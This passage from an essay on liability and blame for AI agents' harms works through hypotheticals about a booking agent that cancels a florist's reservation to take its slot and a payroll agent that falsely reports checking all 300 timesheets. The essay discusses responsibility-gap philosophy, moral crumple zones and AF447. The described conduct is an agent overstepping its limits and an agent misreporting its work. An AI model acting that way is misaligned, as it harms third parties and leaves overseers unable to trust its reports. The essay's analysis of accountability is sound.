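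Most disputes will involve smaller companies and more ordinary accidents. Suppose a caterer in Fresno, California, buys an agent to book unloading times at a wholesale market. One Friday in July, an employee tells it to get the earliest possible time on Saturday. The earliest slot, at 5 a.m., belongs to a florist. The market's booking system doesn't check who is cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancels the florist's and takes the slot. The florist's lorry has to wait in the heat until noon, and $18,000 worth of cut flowers wilt.

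The florist has no contract with the caterer or with the vendor that built the agent, so it sues both for negligence. Because the caterer used the agent and the vendor developed it, AB 316 bars both from arguing in their defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The florist still has to prove that at least one of them was careless.

The florist's case against the caterer depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable. If the agent has a setting that blocks cancellations and it takes five minutes to switch on, the burden of precaution, *B*, is close to zero, and even a small known risk would make it negligent to leave the setting off. If the caterer had no reason to suspect that the agent could change other people's bookings, the florist would have a stronger case against the vendor, particularly if the vendor had seen the same behaviour in its tests. The florist could also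 try a product liability claim against the vendor, if the court accepts that the agent is a product.

The florist could also sue the market. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Here that might be the market, which could have protected every trader by adding one check to its booking system.

If the court finds several of them at fault, it divides the responsibility. Suppose it assigns 50% to the caterer, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the market. In California, the florist can still collect the whole $18,000 from any one of them, since the loss is purely economic. If the caterer pays, it can ask the vendor for $5,400 and the market for $3,600. If the vendor has gone bankrupt by then, the caterer may have to cover some or all of the vendor's share, even if the vendor promised compensation in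 the purchase contract.

The employee who typed the instruction is unlikely to pay anything. If they were careless, their employer is liable, though the employee may still deserve blame.

Each side's chances depend on records, and the same record can help different parties depending on what it contains:

| Record | Helps the florist if | Helps the caterer if | Helps the vendor if |
|---|---|---|---|
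| The market's booking log | The caterer's agent made the cancellation | The market accepted it without checking who was asking | The market accepted it without checking who was asking |
| The agent's instructions and permissions, with dates | Nobody had restricted cancellations | The caterer had allowed only new bookings, and the agent got round the limit | The caterer had turned off an approval step |
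| Earlier alerts and complaints | The agent had done this in May, and the caterer carried on | There had been no earlier sign, or the caterer had paused the agent and investigated | The caterer never reported the May incident |
| The vendor's tests and manual | The vendor knew the agent might do this | The vendor knew but left it out of the manual | The manual warned customers to block cancellations |
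| The lorry's temperature log | The flowers wilted while waiting | The flowers had wilted before 5 a.m. | The flowers had wilted before 5 a.m. |

The market's log is probably the best evidence of what happened, because neither the agent nor the defendants could edit it, and the agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence.

A caterer is usually better off keeping records, even though they could prove that it ignored a warning. Without dated settings, it can't show that it had forbidden cancellations, and a court may penalise it for deleting logs once it expects a claim. In August, 15 state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A small company should preserve everything relating to a complaint as soon as somebody makes one, without waiting for a letter.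 It should also ask the vendor and the market to keep their logs, because routine deletion could remove them within weeks.

After an agent fails, the most useful record may be a note of why it was restarted, which many companies never write. Singh recommends that OpenAI record the evidence and reasons for any decision to restart an evaluation after a failure. If the caterer's agent had cancelled somebody's booking in May, a dated note might read: "Agent paused on 12 May. Vendor says fixed in version 2.3. We tried six cancellations on test bookings and the software blocked all six. Restarted 15 May." If the fix then failed in July, the caterer could still show that it had taken the first incident seriously. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30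 minutes that the alert is false.

California courts don't accept safety measures taken after an accident as proof that a company was negligent before it, so the caterer should block cancellations on Saturday afternoon rather than wait to hear from its lawyer on Monday.

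## Is it fair to blame the person who was supervising?

A court can decide who pays for a harm without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. The caterer's employee will probably pay nothing for the wilted flowers, but the florist may still be furious with them, and so may their boss.

It is hardest to judge whether such anger is fair when the person's job was to check the agent. Suppose the haulage company's payroll agent reports that it has compared all 300 timesheets with the rota, although it never opened 14 of them. The clerk has two hours for 400 requests, or 18 seconds each, and approves the report along with the rest. One of the 14 drivers is underpaid by €640 and can't pay his rent. His manager wants to know who let this through, and the approval log lists only the clerk.

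### When nobody seems to be in control

One possible answer is that nobody deserves blame. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make this answer increasingly common. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual specifies how the machine behaves, so the user is in control as long as it behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
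3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict.
4. For some of what such machines do, it is therefore unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this ordinary case with a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer built the lift system properly, nobody pressed a wrong button, and occasional mistakes are part of how the system learns.

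Two decades earlier, Matthias described a problem much like the payroll clerk's. Adding a supervisor often doesn't help, he argued, because the machine may have information the supervisor lacks or work too fast for the supervisor to follow. And if an expert were available to check every result, there would be little need for the machine.

The payroll agent doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because its underlying model normally stays the same until the vendor replaces it. But Matthias also pointed out that testing a neural network is the only way to find out what it has learned, and that is still largely true.

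The main reply is that people controlled the decisions that mattered. Somebody chose to use the agent, set its limits and decided how many requests one clerk should handle. They didn't need to foresee this particular error to know that errors of this kind would happen. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

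Not knowing which report will be false doesn't seem to excuse the company. People who speed through villages are blamed for hitting a pedestrian even though they couldn't know which one they would hit. A company that knows one report in fifty is false can decide whether to rely on the reports, how to check them and how to help drivers when a false one gets through. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) likewise locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology.

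The reply closes much of the gap, but only by holding responsible the people who made decisions about the agent, and the clerk made none of those decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming the person closest to the failure protects the system's reputation.

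One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall, and recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose.

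The plane's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died when the plane hit the Atlantic, four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

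The French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. One report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish criticises the way the blame stopped with the pilots, though she doesn't claim that they flew well and accepts that they had enough information to recover. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes. The certification rules also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the human the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the human is left to blame.

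Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, which can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An employer might learn from this to read the records before blaming anyone.

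The payroll clerk could easily become a crumple zone. The company could truthfully tell the driver that a member of staff approved his payslip, but this would divert attention from whoever decided that 18 seconds was enough. There is probably no record of that decision, although the software logs every click the clerk makes.

The idea of a crumple zone explains why blame can be unfair, but not how much control a person needs before blame becomes fair.

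### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over them, but had not worked out in detail what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, intended for civilian systems as well as weapons.

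Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers without tracking the animal, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

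Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. That person needn't be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

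The clerk's approval fails the tracking condition. The approval exists so that drivers receive what they earned, but it didn't depend on whether anybody had checked the timesheets. If the agent had opened all 300, it would have written the same report and the clerk would still have approved it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system that has to meet this condition, so a company can't satisfy it merely by putting a person in the loop.

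Tracing is more complicated. The clerk knows whose name is on the approval but may not know how often such reports are false. The vendor may know this from its tests but assume that customers check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that this is a responsibility gap, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

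At the haulage company, that person could be the operations director, who set the clerk's workload and could have asked the vendor for error rates. The condition covers anyone in a position to understand, so not having asked doesn't exempt the director.

The company might also have known that 18 seconds was too short and accepted the risk to save a salary. The arrangement would then track the company's reasons, even though those reasons were bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve wrong goals. The company would be to blame, so there would be no gap to explain.

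The clerk still bears some of the blame. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check before a flight whether the systems they depend on will let them do what they ought to do. Someone who takes on 400 requests a day should likewise notice that they can't check them, and say so. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who are responsible if they failed to do their jobs. Similarly, if the clerk complained in May and nobody acted, the responsibility lies with whoever received the complaint.

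### Who has to answer

The driver who missed his rent may care more about getting an explanation from somebody than about who was in control. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody always owes him one, even if nobody was at fault. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept developed by one of the four, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener.

Kiener holds in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents can demand an explanation, and it would be callous of the driver to reply that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He might satisfy them by explaining that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

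A person can therefore be answerable without being blameworthy. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care, but this would not help him under strict legal liability.

In Baum and colleagues' framework, the main person who must answer for an AI agent's conduct is the principal, who puts the agent to work and writes its normative agenda, the rules and values it works under. The principal must answer to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, so "the AI is a black box" is not an acceptable reply. The principal can deny causing the harm, justify the conduct, or admit a fault but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that nobody could reasonably have avoided. If none of these answers succeeds, the principal may be to blame.

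The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that there was an earlier opportunity. Anyone who lets an agent handle wages can take precautions against pay errors without predicting which driver will lose €640. This resembles the reply to Matthias but claims less, because it uses the earlier opportunity to justify only a duty to explain.

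Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could agree that the lorry driver must speak to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility. For the driver who missed his rent, the label matters little as long as somebody has to reply to him.

A more practical difficulty is that so many people have this duty. Kiener holds that everyone who helped cause an accident is fully answerable for it, including engineers, testers and users, because involving more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. The clerk would be answerable too, and would owe the driver an honest account of having approved the report after 18 seconds. But the driver could ring five people, and each could tell him to try the next. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with the most responsibility first. A company could make this easier by naming in advance one person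 who must answer.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which oversight can fail, and each determines who should answer for it:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Payroll example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something it should cover | Nobody told the agent what to do with a timesheet it can't open | The operator |
| Translation | The system fails to put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The company entered a rule, but the software dropped it | The developer |
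| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda | The agent had the rule, skipped 14 timesheets and reported all 300 | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda | Nobody checked the report against the access log | The operator if it skipped the check, the developer if the records were unusable |

The false report was a compliance failure, and approving it without checking it was an inspection failure, so the vendor and the company must both answer for what happened. If none of the four failures had occurred and the driver had still lost money, the company would owe him an explanation but wouldn't deserve blame.

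The scheme is too easy on an operator whose agent keeps misreporting. The first false report may be the vendor's failure, but a company that learns of it and keeps relying on the reports has made its own decision. Baum and colleagues would probably agree, since they hold that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that can't be made overseeable.

They also limit their account to a single human principal, and say it needs further work before it can cover organisations or several people who share oversight. In the haulage company, the director sets the agent's task and the clerk inspects its work. Calling the result an inspection failure doesn't settle whether the clerk is at fault for not checking or the director is at fault for leaving no time to check.

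### Luck and paperwork

Blame after an accident also depends on luck. Suppose five clerks each approve ten reports a month without reading them, and 2% of reports are false. The chance that all ten of a clerk's reports are true is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In a typical month, four of the five would look competent and the other would be blamed for approving a false report, although all five had done the same thing.

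Baum and colleagues reply that their framework redistributes luck rather than removing it. Luck now lies in whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well on a given day. The principal has to answer either way, and an unlucky principal can offer an excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

This works for answerability, because having to explain bad luck is not a punishment, but it works less well for blame. They concede that luck can affect whether the principal's answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame, and blame is what a supervisor fears. Also, nobody will demand an explanation from the four lucky clerks. An employer can reduce the unfairness by reviewing a sample of everyone's approvals, including those that turned out well. If all five clerks approve reports unread, the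 problem is with the job, and the employer shouldn't discipline only the clerk whose report was false.

Another objection is that an agenda can become empty paperwork and create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues reply that three features of their method make the illusion easier to recognise. A real agenda gives reasons, not just rules, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the principal remains answerable however complete the paperwork is.

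The last point is the strongest, because it means a company can't discharge its duty to the driver by producing a signed form. The other two help only people who can see the documents and have time to study them, and a company's written reasons can be as insincere as its written rules. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that affected people need recognised standing and resources to challenge what an agent did, and that their framework can't supply either. So the reply shows how an outsider could expose sham oversight, but not that anyone will. Planted errors test oversight more directly, because good paperwork can't improve the result.

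Sham oversight also puts a supervisor in the crumple zone. If the approval screen makes the clerk tick a box marked "I have checked this report", the clerk will make a false statement hundreds of times a day. The company wrote that statement and could have worked out that nobody could truthfully tick the box.

### When blame is fair

It is fair to blame an individual supervisor only if they had the knowledge, time, competence and authority to prevent the harm, and failed to use them. If one of these was missing, the employer usually has to answer for its absence:

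| Condition | What the clerk needed | What the employer must do if it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know, or be able to find out easily, that reports can be false and which records to check | Explain why nobody told the clerk, and provide error rates and access to the logs |
| Time | To be able to make the check within working hours | Answer for the workload, and cut the number of requests or hire somebody |
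| Competence | To be able to recognise a wrong payslip | Answer for the appointment, and train the clerk or move them without penalty |
| Authority | To be able to reject the report and hold up payment | Look at whoever did have the authority, and give it to the clerk from now on |

Until the employer fixes the problem, it should restrict what the agent does rather than keep relying on a supervisor who can't supervise it.

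A missing condition doesn't excuse a supervisor who caused it to be missing. Like the drunk driver, a clerk who skipped the training, or who assured the director that 400 requests were no trouble, is responsible because of that earlier choice. This exception shouldn't cover a clerk who kept quiet because the last person to complain lost their job.

A shortage of time doesn't excuse everything either. The clerk could properly check only about 60 of the 400 requests, and may deserve blame for choosing them badly. If the driver had phoned that morning to say that his timesheet wouldn't open, the clerk would have had a good reason to spend two minutes on that request. But if nothing distinguished it from the other 399, it's hard to see what the clerk did wrong.

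The same conditions apply to the director. If the vendor concealed how often the agent's reports were false, the director may have an excuse, and the vendor is more to blame. But the director could have known without being told that one clerk couldn't check 400 requests a day.

Some employers might try to settle the matter by having the clerk sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the agent does. Kiener's *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) discusses a similar idea, that military commanders can and must agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for harm done by autonomous weapons under their command. It defends a more modest proposal, that people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system does, even after the harm is done.

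The modest version suits the director, who could phone the driver and offer to answer for what happened without waiting for an inquiry to divide up the fault. The stronger version would be unfair to the clerk, because a signature can give the driver somebody to ask but still leaves the clerk with only 18 seconds.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself be morally responsible. *Uncovering the gap* presents a choice between two views. Either the supposed responsibility gap is the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that it is hard to single anyone out, or organisations can be responsible as collective agents. It is unfair on either view to blame only the last person who handled the report. This company is responsible if companies can be, and if they can't, the inquiry has to extend to the director and anyone else who chose the agent and set the workload.

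Sometimes the clerk will deserve the blame. Suppose the company had sent the clerk only 60 requests a day, provided the error rates and the access log, trained them and let them stop any payment, but the clerk had spent the afternoon booking a holiday. The manager would be right to be angry with the clerk. The letter to the driver should still come from the company, because the company put an agent in charge of checking his hours.
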